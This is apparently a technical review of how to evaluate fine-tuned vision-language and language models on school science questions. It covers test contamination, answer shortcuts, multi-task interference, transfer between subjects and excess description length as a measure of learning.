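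I expect CLIP's gain to be much smaller on held-out skills. Its original gain could still be real, because learning Punnett squares doesn't teach a pupil about magnets. The held-out test measures how much of the training carries over to other skills: familiarity with the format, better reading of diagrams, and any shortcuts that work across the whole site. To check whether CLIP learned a particular skill, an experimenter would train it on that skill and then test it on another publisher's questions about the same skill, with different wording and drawings.

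### Near-duplicates

Developers often look for overlap between training and test data by searching for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. This misses reworded questions. Such questions can be looked for in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, because that data is public. Its developers had tried to filter out test questions, but a search by meaning, covering 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, found equivalents for every problem in the programming test MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a harder test.

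Training on rewritten test questions can raise scores even on test questions that have no equivalent in the training data. Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, along with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half left out of the training data. On a different test built from detective stories, accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%, so the model had not become noticeably better at solving mysteries in general.

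Like the second half of MuSR, the STEM test has new questions from the same source as the training questions. Shen and colleagues removed duplicates, but they don't say whether that included near-duplicates. An n-gram check would be of little use for finding them, because two questions can have the same text, such as "Which fraction is less?", but different pictures and answers. It could also miss questions that use the same drawing of a beaker with different wording.

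### Answering without the picture or the question

The most direct way to look for shortcuts is to remove something the model should need. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests four versions of each question: complete, without the question text, without the image, and with only the answer options.

Models often do well without the image. In *MMGist* (2026), Yuan, Ruan and colleagues gave five recent models only the text of questions from 18 tests. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams from grade-school science, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of university subjects. The team discarded the questions that the models could usually answer this way, 40.7% of the 23,250. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test, removing the images lowered the average accuracy of several commercial models by 21.3 points, to 51.5%. Guessing would score 25.9%, so the models kept more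 than half of their lead over guessing.

A model that scores highly without the image may already know the answers, as a pupil might know how a volcano works without the diagram, so the score isn't necessarily due to a flaw in the test's design. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Ellis Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated such knowledge from patterns in the test. They split a test's questions into five parts, fine-tuned a language model on the text of four parts and tested it on the fifth, without images. They repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The model's score before this training reflects what it already knew, and the gain reflects what it could learn from the other questions.

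| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The scores are mostly the average probability that the model gave to the right option, and the gains were calculated from unrounded figures. The gains are by far the largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which test spatial understanding with questions made from templates. Over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and a bookcase was never the right answer in the 42 that included one. On MMMU, the model learned almost nothing from the other questions, although GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right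 without the images, probably mostly from knowledge.

In an experiment much like the fine-tuning of CLIP, the team also trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. Because the model gained 18.8 points without seeing the videos, the 20.4-point gain with them does not by itself show that it became much better at judging space.

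This doesn't prove that 18.8 of the 20.4 points came from shortcuts, because a model with the video may reach the same answers by watching it. But when Ellis Brown and colleagues removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to answer from such patterns, training raised the score by 17.4 points with the videos and 11.7 without, so a larger share of the gain depended on the video.

A model can sometimes also pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on new questions from the same tests.

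| Test | Guessing | Options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |

Some of the patterns are easy to see. In a biology question from MMLU-Pro, the right option is much longer than the others. In a question about entropy, the right answer, "0", is the only option without a unit. Before fine-tuning, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Fine-tuning raised that score by 18 points without showing it any questions.

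A model that could use these patterns doesn't always do so when it also sees the question. One check is whether training raises accuracy more on complete questions than on the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports this result for a model trained to reason before answering. The difference is better evidence of a real improvement than the score on complete questions by itself.

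CLIP can learn this kind of shortcut even though it always receives a picture. Let v be the vector for a picture, t the vector for a question joined to one of its options, and v̄ the average picture vector for that skill. The similarity is then

v · t = v̄ · t + (v − v̄) · t.

The first term, v̄ · t, is the same for every picture. If "3:1" is the right ratio more often than the other options on a skill, fine-tuning can raise this term for texts that end in "3:1", and CLIP will get more questions right without using the pictures better. An experimenter could measure this effect by replacing every picture vector with v̄ and scoring the answers again, which needs no new training. This only works for questions with text options. For picture options, the experimenter could replace every text vector with the average text vector instead.

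Shen and colleagues don't report a test like this. Their language models worked from captions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 74.6% in engineering, so many of those questions can be answered without the picture. But the language models weren't trained on the dataset, so their scores can't show which shortcuts a model could learn from fine-tuning.

### More options and longer questions

The trained models' accuracy held steady on questions with more options, and Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that the models weren't guessing. That evidence is weak because questions with different numbers of options often test different skills.

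Adding options doesn't always make shortcuts less effective, which is a further problem for the argument. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's questions from four options to ten, using a language model to write the extra wrong answers. Expected accuracy from random guessing fell from 25% to 10%, but accuracy from the options alone, without the question, rose slightly from 39% to 41%. A model that relied entirely on patterns in the options would have looked just as steady as CLIP. IXL's wrong options may not have the same weakness, but CLIP's steady accuracy doesn't rule it out.

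Varying the number of options on the same questions would be more informative. Removing two wrong options from each four-option question should raise the score of a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but wouldn't change the score of a model that never guesses. This would give a reasonable estimate of guessing, but detecting shortcuts would still require a version without pictures.

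The team suspected that a learned bias explained the trained models' better scores on the longest questions. But if a bias can raise accuracy on those questions, it could also keep accuracy level on questions with four options, which the team treats as a sign of real skill. The team had no test that could distinguish bias from skill.

Having few long questions limits the effect of such a bias only if shorter questions don't have it. A bias that is equally common in short and long questions wouldn't show up in the plot of accuracy against length.

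### ScienceQA

ScienceQA, an older dataset of school questions, also lets researchers compare prompting with fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues report that it has 21,208 questions on 379 skills. They count 167 of those skills as science, and most of the rest are in social science and language.

Pan Lu and colleagues introduced the ScienceQA dataset in *Learn to Explain* (2022). They gave GPT-3 captions in place of the pictures, and it scored 74.0% zero-shot. Adding two solved examples to the prompt left the score at 74.0%, while adding examples with explanations raised it to 75.2%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller language model, scored 70.1% after fine-tuning on the training questions and 74.1% when it also learned to write explanations. People scored 88.4%.

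The fine-tuned model scored lower than the prompted one, but they are different models, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Comparing GPT-3's scores with and without examples is more informative. Two examples made no difference, which suggests that the answer format wasn't lowering its score. On the Turkish school questions, by contrast, five examples raised Gemma 7B's score by 20 points.

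In 2023, the vision-language model LLaVA reached 90.9% after fine-tuning on ScienceQA, higher than the human score. Only about half of the questions include a picture, and GPT-4 scored 82.7% from text alone, so much of LLaVA's score probably didn't depend on interpreting pictures.

ScienceQA has the same weakness as the STEM dataset. Its developers split it at random by question, and it has about 34 training questions per skill, so a model can train on most of the skills in the test. Both datasets come from IXL, so ScienceQA would also be a poor independent test for a model fine-tuned on STEM, which may have trained on some of the same questions.

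LLaVA's developers also removed the pretraining stage in which the model learned to connect a picture encoder to a language model. Fine-tuning on ScienceQA then gave 85.8% accuracy instead of 90.9%. The encoder and the language model were still pretrained, so the 5.1-point drop measures only the contribution of the connecting stage.

### Training from scratch

An experimenter could measure the total contribution of pretraining by training a network with CLIP's design but random initial weights on the same school questions. Shen and colleagues don't report this comparison. If this network matched fine-tuned CLIP's 87.0% in science, the training questions alone would be enough for it to learn whatever the test measures. If it stayed near the 38.6% expected from guessing, fine-tuned CLIP's success would depend on something from pretraining, which could be school knowledge or just the ability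 to recognise shapes and read English.

In 2019, David Saxton and colleagues at DeepMind published *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, an early study of school mathematics that used only models trained from scratch. They wrote a program that generated 2 million training questions for each of 56 question types, in areas such as arithmetic, algebra and probability. The questions were based on the UK school curriculum up to age 16. The models had to write out the answers, so they couldn't use patterns in a list of options.

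The team tested each model on new questions from the same range as the training data (interpolation) and on questions beyond that range, such as those with larger numbers or longer sums (extrapolation). The best model, a transformer with about 30 million weights, scored 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation. It could add up six ones but gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. It correctly answered 14 of 40 questions from real exams for 16-year-olds.

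These scores are now of historical interest, but the design would still be useful for the STEM dataset. Several IXL skills come in versions with different number ranges, such as counting on ten frames up to 3 and up to 10. An experimenter could train a model on the smaller numbers and test it on the larger ones. A model that had learned to count should do much better than one that had only learned what three counters look like.

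Danny Hernandez and colleagues proposed a way to express pretraining's contribution as an amount of data in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain performance after fine-tuning on D_F examples, and an untrained copy needs D_E examples to reach the same performance. The effective data transferred is

D_T = D_E − D_F.

Few-shot CLIP scored 75.2% in science after training on 1,312 questions. If a copy without pretraining needed 60,000 questions to match that score, pretraining would have saved 58,688 training questions. If the copy couldn't match it even with all 112,120 training questions, the saving would be more than 110,808.

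Hernandez and colleagues measured performance by how well models predicted Python code, after pretraining on ordinary text. When fine-tuning data was scarce, their results fitted the formula

D_T ≈ k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38,

where N is the number of weights in the model and k is a constant for the kind of pretraining and the task. Ten times as much fine-tuning data raised the effective data transferred by a factor of only 1.5, so pretraining made up a smaller share of the total. A model ten times as large gained a factor of 2.4. The exponents for school questions could be very different, but the general pattern probably holds, and pretraining would matter more with 16 questions per skill than with the full training set.

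Effective data transferred measures everything useful from pretraining, including basic vision and language. To isolate the school knowledge, researchers would also need to compare the model with one pretrained on a similar amount of data with school material removed.

### When fine-tuning adds something new

It's tempting to assume that if a pretrained model learns a skill from far fewer examples than an untrained one, it must already have had the skill. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that this doesn't follow, at least for a simple kind of network. The correct answer for an input x is a sum of m + 1 features:

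y = Σᵢ max(0, x · wᵢ*), with i running from 1 to m + 1.

Each wᵢ* is a direction in the input, and a feature responds when x points partly that way. The network learned the first m directions exactly during pretraining, but it has not learned the last one. Fine-tuning has to find that direction using a unit whose weight vector starts out tiny and points in a random direction.

In the training method studied, the weights that combine the features change much faster than the features' directions. A unit's direction changes at a speed proportional to 1/‖wᵢ‖², where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of its weight vector. The tiny unit therefore turns quickly and reaches the missing direction, while the pretrained units barely move. The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to d, the number of values in the input, regardless of how many features the network already had. A network with random weights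 can't learn the whole task from that many examples, because it has to find every direction.

Boursier and Flammarion assume random inputs, perfect pretraining and features at right angles, conditions far from CLIP's. But their result is a counterexample to the inference Shen and colleagues draw from few-shot training. The pretrained network learns quickly because it already has the other features, and the feature it learns is new.

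Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for new abilities in six real CLIP-type models. They fine-tuned the models on general photographs or pictures of birds, and tested them repeatedly during training. In one test, a model had to match a picture with the name of its class. Another test used a description instead of the name, such as one giving a bird's colours and markings.

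The team compared several ways of training. Some used only names and some used names with descriptions. A third method processed the names and descriptions separately, and a fourth also left out the name's contribution half the time. These are the median accuracies of the six models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Names only | Names and descriptions | Separated | Separated, names often left out |
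|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match by name | 79.7 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Match by description | 29.9 | 32.2 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 44.6 |

All four methods raised the score for names by 5 or 6 points, but their effects on the score for descriptions ranged from a small loss to a gain of almost 15 points. The name had been acting as a shortcut. In one model fine-tuned on birds, pairing the right description with the wrong name lowered accuracy by 73 to 91 points, while pairing the right name with the wrong description lowered it by only about 1 to 11.

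Onda and colleagues say that a model has acquired an ability when its score rises above the pretrained model's. That definition includes abilities the model already had but couldn't use. CLIP, for example, could record which colour belonged to which object and still choose the wrong caption. The gains are good evidence that fine-tuning changed what the models could do, but weaker evidence that it taught them something that wasn't already in their vectors.

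Some gains carried over to classes that weren't in the fine-tuning data, but these were often small and sometimes temporary. One model trained only on the names of birds became more accurate at matching other birds by description, rising from about 14% to a peak of at least 15.6%, but then fell back almost to where it started. With the fourth method, the same ability peaked around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the score on the names of the training birds peaked at epoch 60.

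Shen and colleagues chose the version of CLIP that scored best on validation questions, which covered the same skills as the training questions. An earlier version might have done better on skills outside the training set. Anyone testing held-out skills should therefore save several versions during fine-tuning and test them all.

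## Multi-task training: what one model gains and loses across subjects

The CLIP model trained on all four subjects scored 5.7 points higher in engineering than the single-subject model, but 11.5 points lower in technology and 0.7 lower in both science and mathematics. Shen and colleagues attribute the engineering gain to content that engineering shares with science, such as chemical experiments, and the technology loss to the small number of technology questions.

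Shared content is a plausible explanation, though the paper didn't test it. A shortage of questions can't fully explain the technology result, because the combined model also scored below zero-shot CLIP.

### How one subject changes another

In multi-task training, every subject adjusts the same weights. If subject i supplies a fraction pᵢ of the training questions, the average penalty that training tries to reduce is

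L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄,

where Lᵢ is the average penalty for errors in subject i. The gradient gᵢ lists how fast Lᵢ would change with each weight. A training step moves the weights a small distance η against the weighted sum of the gradients, so the technology penalty changes by about

−η × (p_tech g_tech · g_tech + p_math g_tech · g_math + …).

The technology term always lowers the penalty. The mathematics term also lowers it if the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if they point in opposing ones. Researchers call the first effect positive transfer and the second negative transfer, or interference. Mathematics questions might cause interference by training CLIP's image encoder to ignore colour, which rarely matters in geometry but helps to identify a logo.

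The fractions matter because the STEM training set has 100 times as many mathematics questions as technology questions. If the two subjects' gradients are equally long and training uses every question equally often, a cosine similarity of −0.01 between the gradients is enough for the mathematics term to cancel the technology term.

### Sampling rules

Shen and colleagues say only that they trained on a mixture of the four training sets, with a maximum of 200,000 samples. The simplest rule is proportional mixing, in which each subject's share matches its share of the available questions. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the language model T5, compares this rule with several others. One puts a cap on the size that counts for each dataset. Another uses a temperature T:

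pᵢ = nᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ nⱼ^(1/T),

where nᵢ is the number of training questions in subject i. A temperature of 1 gives proportional mixing, and a very high one gives nearly equal shares. With 200,000 samples, the STEM subjects would get roughly these amounts:

| Subject | Available | Proportional | Cap of 30,000 | Temperature 2 | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 515,482 | 159,900 | 77,700 | 116,300 | 50,000 |
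| Science | 112,120 | 34,800 | 77,700 | 54,300 | 50,000 |
| Engineering | 12,055 | 3,700 | 31,200 | 17,800 | 50,000 |
| Technology | 5,140 | 1,600 | 13,300 | 11,600 | 50,000 |

Under proportional mixing, a batch of 128 questions contains one technology question on average. Equal mixing would repeat each technology question about ten times and leave out 90% of the mathematics questions.

Upweighting has a similar effect without the repetition. The experimenter keeps the proportional batches but multiplies the penalty on each technology question, by about 31 to match equal mixing. But each update then depends heavily on whichever one or two technology questions are in the batch.

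In the T5 experiments, a temperature of 2 worked best in most cases. For most tasks, results peaked at a particular cap and were worse above and below it. Separate models for each task still did better than the multi-task model.

### Engineering and technology

If Shen and colleagues used proportional mixing and their limits count repeated questions, the combined model trained on about 1,600 technology questions. Few-shot CLIP trained on a similar number, at most 1,440 (144 questions for up to ten passes), but it scored 70.9% in technology while the combined model scored 60.4%. The main difference in their training was the combined model's other 198,000 questions, so interference from the other subjects explains the drop better than scarcity alone. The scarcity of technology questions would explain why so little in the training counteracted the interference.

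The choice of stopping point may have made this worse. The team used the validation score to decide when to stop training, but they don't say how they averaged it across subjects. If they pooled all the validation questions, mathematics made up 80% of the score and technology 0.8%. A 10-point fall in technology would lower the score by 0.08 points, and a 0.1-point gain in mathematics would offset it.

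A training budget and stopping point that favoured mathematics could therefore explain the loss in technology, but not the gain in engineering, which also had a tiny share of the mixture. On the same assumptions, the combined model was trained on about 3,700 engineering questions, while the separate engineering model could have been trained on up to 100,000 by repeating its training set eight times. The combined model may have been trained on 60% more mathematics questions than the separate model's limit allowed, but it scored slightly lower in mathematics.

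The subjects' content fits the results better. The six engineering skills are identifying laboratory tools, recognising safety equipment, finding the question an experiment answers, telling control groups from experimental ones, telling independent variables from dependent ones, and evaluating tests of designs. All of these could appear in a science course. The technology skills include topics such as cables, fonts, icons and logos.

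But engineering and science questions also come from the same website, IXL, while technology questions come from two others. The engineering gain could come from practice with IXL's drawings and long passages rather than from scientific knowledge. It could also come from longer training, since 200,000 samples allow about 1,560 updates and 100,000 allow about 780. Or the separate engineering model may have overfitted to its 12,055 questions.

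A few more runs could separate these explanations:

| Run | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Test the existing science and mathematics models on technology | A score near 60% would show that training on another subject is enough to cause the drop |
| Train on engineering with science, then on engineering with mathematics, for the same number of updates | A gain only with science would favour shared content over IXL's general style |
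| Repeat the four-subject run with equal mixing | A technology score near 72% would point to the sampling rule |
| Score each subject separately throughout the original run | A higher technology score earlier on would point to the stopping point |

The test of the existing models needs no new training. The other runs would each need several seeds, especially to interpret the 0.7-point losses in science and mathematics.

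### UnifiedQA and the first MMLU results

Older experiments with text questions also found that the benefit of mixing datasets depends on which ones are mixed. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5 on a mixture of question-answering datasets, including school science questions and English reading exams. They mixed the datasets equally, although their sizes ranged from about 1,000 to 130,000 training questions. The single model did almost as well as T5 models trained for each dataset, and better on average. The team suggests that earlier mixtures did not help because their tasks were too different.

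They also retrained the model with one dataset left out at a time. Without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the BoolQ score fell from 90.2 to 8.3, while no other score changed by more than a point. Guessing "yes" or "no" would score about 50%, so the model must usually have given some other kind of answer, and the drop is mostly evidence about the answer format. Without OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the OpenBookQA score fell only from 86.0 to 77.8, and the score on a harder set of school science questions fell from 75.6 to 74.0.

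The largest UnifiedQA model was also the best performer in the original MMLU experiments, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* reported in 2020. These scores are now of historical interest:

| Model | Weights | Setting | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | Multi-task training on other datasets | 48.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Up to five examples in the prompt | 43.9 |
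| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | Multi-task training on other datasets | 43.7 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Zero-shot | 37.7 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Fine-tuned | 32.4 |
| Guessing | | | 25.0 |

UnifiedQA beat a prompted model 16 times its size, which is good evidence that training on question answering can make up for a model's smaller size. The comparison doesn't measure how much the training mixture added, because the two models had different pretraining and there is no score for T5 without the mixture.

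GPT-2 trained on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions and about 1,800 practice questions from MMLU itself, but it still scored 11 points below the 3-billion-weight UnifiedQA. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* attributes such differences to T5's larger pretraining dataset. That is plausible, but UnifiedQA also had twice as many weights and trained on other question formats.

### Two mixtures of mathematics questions

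Mishra, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *NumGLUE*, provide a cleaner comparison, because they trained the same kind of model on each of eight arithmetic tasks and then on all of them together. They also tried oversampling, which repeats questions from small tasks until every task appears equally often. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one:

| Task | Questions | Separate models | One model | One model, oversampled |
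|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts and arithmetic | 404 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Science facts and arithmetic | 1,620 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Comparing quantities | 807 | 50.8 | 58.0 | 47.8 |
| Fill in the blank | 1,100 | 22.2 | 31.4 | 35.9 |
| Reading, answer is a number | 54,212 | 66.6 | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| Reading, other answers | 32,724 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 53.7 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 9,702 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
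| Word problems | 1,266 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 22.4 |
| Average | | 43.4 | 46.8 | 42.0 |

The clearest gains are in word problems and fill-in-the-blank questions. Both are small tasks, and the fill-in-the-blank questions are rewritten word problems, so the gains look like positive transfer from shared content. Being small wasn't enough for a task to improve, since the two that needed outside facts gained nothing.

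Oversampling lowered the scores on the two large reading tasks by about 24 and 17 points compared with the ordinary mixture. The rise from 0 to 7.4 on the smallest task amounts to about 6 more correct answers on its 81 test questions. Equal mixing might similarly raise the technology score in the STEM experiment but lower the mathematics score, so a middle setting, such as a temperature of 2, would be sensible to try.

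*Līla*, a larger collection from the same year, seems to show a much bigger benefit. Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-weight language model to write short programs that solve mathematics questions. One model trained on all 23 tasks averaged 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 23 separate models averaged 0.394. On datasets held out from training, the multi-task model scored 0.448 and the separate models scored 0.238. The multi-task model still did worse on some tasks, including questions that need science formulas, where it scored 0.181 compared with 0.239 for the separate model.

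However, the 23 tasks overlap because they come from sorting the same questions in four ways, by mathematical topic, language, format and the knowledge required. "Advanced math" and "real-world knowledge" have identical scores for every model, evidently because they contain the same questions. The combined model's advantage therefore comes from training on more questions of the same kind as well as from any transfer between different kinds. The team also describes choosing the held-out datasets separately for each task. If a dataset held out for one task remained in the training data for another, the combined model had an unfair advantage on that dataset.

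### Order and interference in newer models

Recent work on mixing subjects mostly uses reinforcement learning. The model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that reach correct answers more likely. The results may not carry over to CLIP's fine-tuning, but the experiments have much better controls.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions from each subject, either mixed together or one subject after another. They tested science with GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and logic with puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

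| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |

The two training sequences used the same questions, but their logic scores differ by 23.5 points. In a test with two subjects, a model trained on science scored 38.3% in science, then fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics. When the further training was on logic or puzzles instead, its science score was 37.5%. Mixing the subjects during training avoided the large losses, but the mixed model's lead in logic is doubtful because the paper also gives a score of 97.7% for the logic-only model.

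Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also found little interference when they used 3,000 examples from each of six areas: mathematics, programming, science, logic, predicting what programs do, and reading tables. The mixed models generally matched or beat the single-subject ones. They chose the version of each model with the best average over 13 tests, so a large subject couldn't dominate the choice as mathematics may have done for CLIP.

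Question difficulty also mattered. Compared with training on a mixture of difficulties, training only on harder mathematics problems raised the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from 52.1% to 58.4%, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Much of that loss came after about 100 of the 200 training steps, so stopping earlier would have shown a smaller loss in programming.

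### What transfer shows about shared skills

If training on one subject raises scores on another, the two must share something, though not necessarily knowledge of either subject. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games alone raised algebra scores by 21.8 points, averaged over three runs. The paper suggests that both involve satisfying constraints. The models might also have learned something more general, such as checking their work or finishing with an answer the scoring program could read.

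In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the answer format probably explains much of the transfer to science. At the start of training, the model scored about 10% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Training on puzzles raised its score from 10.7% to 29.2%, only slightly better than guessing. After training on mathematics or logic, it still scored below 25%. Yang and colleagues interpret these gains as partly activated scientific reasoning, but a model that had only learned to give a valid answer would improve similarly.

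Cheng and colleagues use transfer between subject areas to distinguish elicited skills from taught ones. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other areas, which they take as a sign that the models had learned these skills in pretraining. Scores in the other three areas improved mainly with training on their own examples, so they think those skills were more likely to be new. They reduced the format problem by continuing each run until the validation score levelled off, and found the same pattern in a larger model that was better at following instructions from the start. Still, they inferred how much of each area was in the pretraining data rather than measuring it. A model may also need examples from an area because the task is unfamiliar, even if it has the underlying skill.

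A model can show negative transfer without having lost what it learned. The combined CLIP scored low on technology, but its picture vectors may still contain information about what logos and cables look like. A linear probe could check this. Another check would be to train the combined model on the 144 few-shot technology questions. If its score quickly returned to about 71%, it had probably kept most of that information.

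Broad multi-task training also makes a later zero-shot score harder to interpret. UnifiedQA's MMLU score counts as zero-shot, as FLAN's scores did, even though the model had been trained on nearly 400,000 other questions, including some from multiple-choice exams and school science. GPT-3 had no such training before its zero-shot test.

The same would happen if the combined CLIP took a geography test from IXL. It might score 15 points higher than the released CLIP without having learned any geography, because it had already practised with the site's drawings and answer format. To find out how much of a zero-shot score comes from pretraining, an experimenter would need to test the model as it was before multi-task training on the same questions, using a readout that doesn't depend on practice with the format.

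## Measuring how little training a skill needs

A model that already has a skill should need far less training to show it than a model that has to learn it. Of the two language models that scored 25% on lettered science questions before fine-tuning and 70% after, only one had learned geology in pretraining. That model might reach 70% after training on a few dozen questions, while the other might need several thousand.

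The starting score can't reveal this difference. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) proves this for models in general. Suppose two models start with the same score, and a small dose of training raises one by 20 points and the other by 2. A prediction based only on the starting score would be the same for both, so it must be wrong by at least 9 points for one of them. Finding out how a model responds to training requires training it a little and measuring the change.

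Researchers have measured the amount of training in bits of information, in adjustable weights and in examples.

### Bits absorbed in training

Donoway and colleagues count bits. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), uses the same penalty as pretraining, so a model that gives the right answer a probability p has a loss of −log₂ p bits. For n training examples,

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_final), with i running from 1 to n.

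Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example for the first time, and L_final is the finished model's average loss on test questions. Training often makes several passes through the data. Only losses from the first pass enter the sum, but later passes can change EDL by lowering L_final.

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 questions with four options each. Its loss starts at 2 bits, the same as guessing evenly, and ends at 0.5 bits, the loss of a model that always gives the right option a probability of about 71%. If the loss stays at 2 bits for the first 10 questions and then drops to 0.5, those 10 contribute 1.5 bits each and the rest contribute nothing, so EDL is 15 bits. If the loss instead falls at a constant rate over all 10,000 questions, the average excess is 0.75 bits and EDL is 7,500 bits, which is 500 times as large.

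The name comes from a way of sending data. Alice and Bob have the same training questions and identical copies of the starting model, but only Alice has the answers. She wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers, so she sends him the answers one at a time rather than billions of weights. Both use the model's current probabilities as a code, in which an answer with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. After each answer, both train their copies in the same way, so the copies stay identical and the code usually improves.

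Alice sends 12,500 bits in total in the slow case and 5,015 in the fast case. Even the finished model would need about 5,000 bits to encode the answers to 10,000 new questions, because its predictions for many of them are still uncertain. Subtracting 5,000 leaves 7,500 bits in the slow case and 15 in the fast case, which is the information the model absorbed that helps it answer new questions.

Donoway and colleagues assume that the training and test questions are random draws from the same source, and that, on average, an update doesn't make the model worse on new questions. Under these assumptions, the average EDL can't be negative. Overfitting breaks the second assumption and can make the average EDL negative.

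EDL can be small even when the improvement is large. In the fast case, EDL is 0.0015 bits per question, although the loss fell by 1.5 bits. The paper's formula makes EDL per example a lower bound on the improvement in loss, but the paper describes it as an upper bound.

Very small values are also hard to measure in a long run. If the loss varies by about 1 bit from question to question, the total over 10,000 questions varies randomly by about 100 bits, which would hide an EDL of 15 bits. Over 100 questions the total varies by about 10 bits, so averaging several short runs would work better.

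### Random answers, rare questions and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues use artificial cases to show what EDL measures. In one, the training answers are random. A model can memorise them, but this doesn't help it answer new questions, so EDL should average zero however long training lasts. Experimenters can use this as a check by shuffling the answers and measuring EDL again.

The check assumes that the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy before training. Suppose a model is 95% confident on every two-option question but right only half the time. Its average loss is about 2.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for giving each option 50%. Training on random answers can teach it to be less confident, which lowers its loss on new questions. EDL would then be positive, although the model learned nothing about the subject.

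A rule that helps only on rare questions could also easily go undetected in an EDL calculated over all four subjects of the STEM dataset. If a rule saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions, learning it lowers the average loss by π × Δ. Technology makes up 0.8% of the dataset, so a rule that saved 1.5 bits on every technology question would lower the average loss by only 0.012 bits.

Answer formats cause the opposite problem. A language model may quickly learn to begin each reply with "The answer is", which saves bits on every question. If the experimenter counts the loss on those words, EDL includes what the model learned about the format as well as the skill. The experimenter can avoid this by counting only the loss on the answer itself, or by teaching the format beforehand.

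The most useful case is a task made up of K separate concepts. The model learns a concept completely from one example, which saves Δ bits on later questions about it. With n examples drawn at random,

EDL ≈ K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

When n is much smaller than K, the finished model still fails on most test questions, so its loss is close to the losses during training and EDL is small. EDL per example rises as the examples cover more concepts, and peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept. After that, most examples repeat what the model has already learned, so EDL per example falls.

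Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall from the start for an elicited skill, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. They therefore look at both the total EDL and how EDL changes with the size of the training set. They don't give a threshold in bits that separates elicited skills from taught ones.

### Teaching the skill beforehand

The best test of a measure like this uses models whose earlier training the experimenter controls. Donoway and colleagues preview such an experiment. They first taught a model multiplication in operator notation, such as 7 × 8, then measured how much information it needed to learn a target task. The multiplication training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from that of a taught skill to that of an elicited one. In the same set of experiments, shuffling the answers brought EDL close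 to zero.

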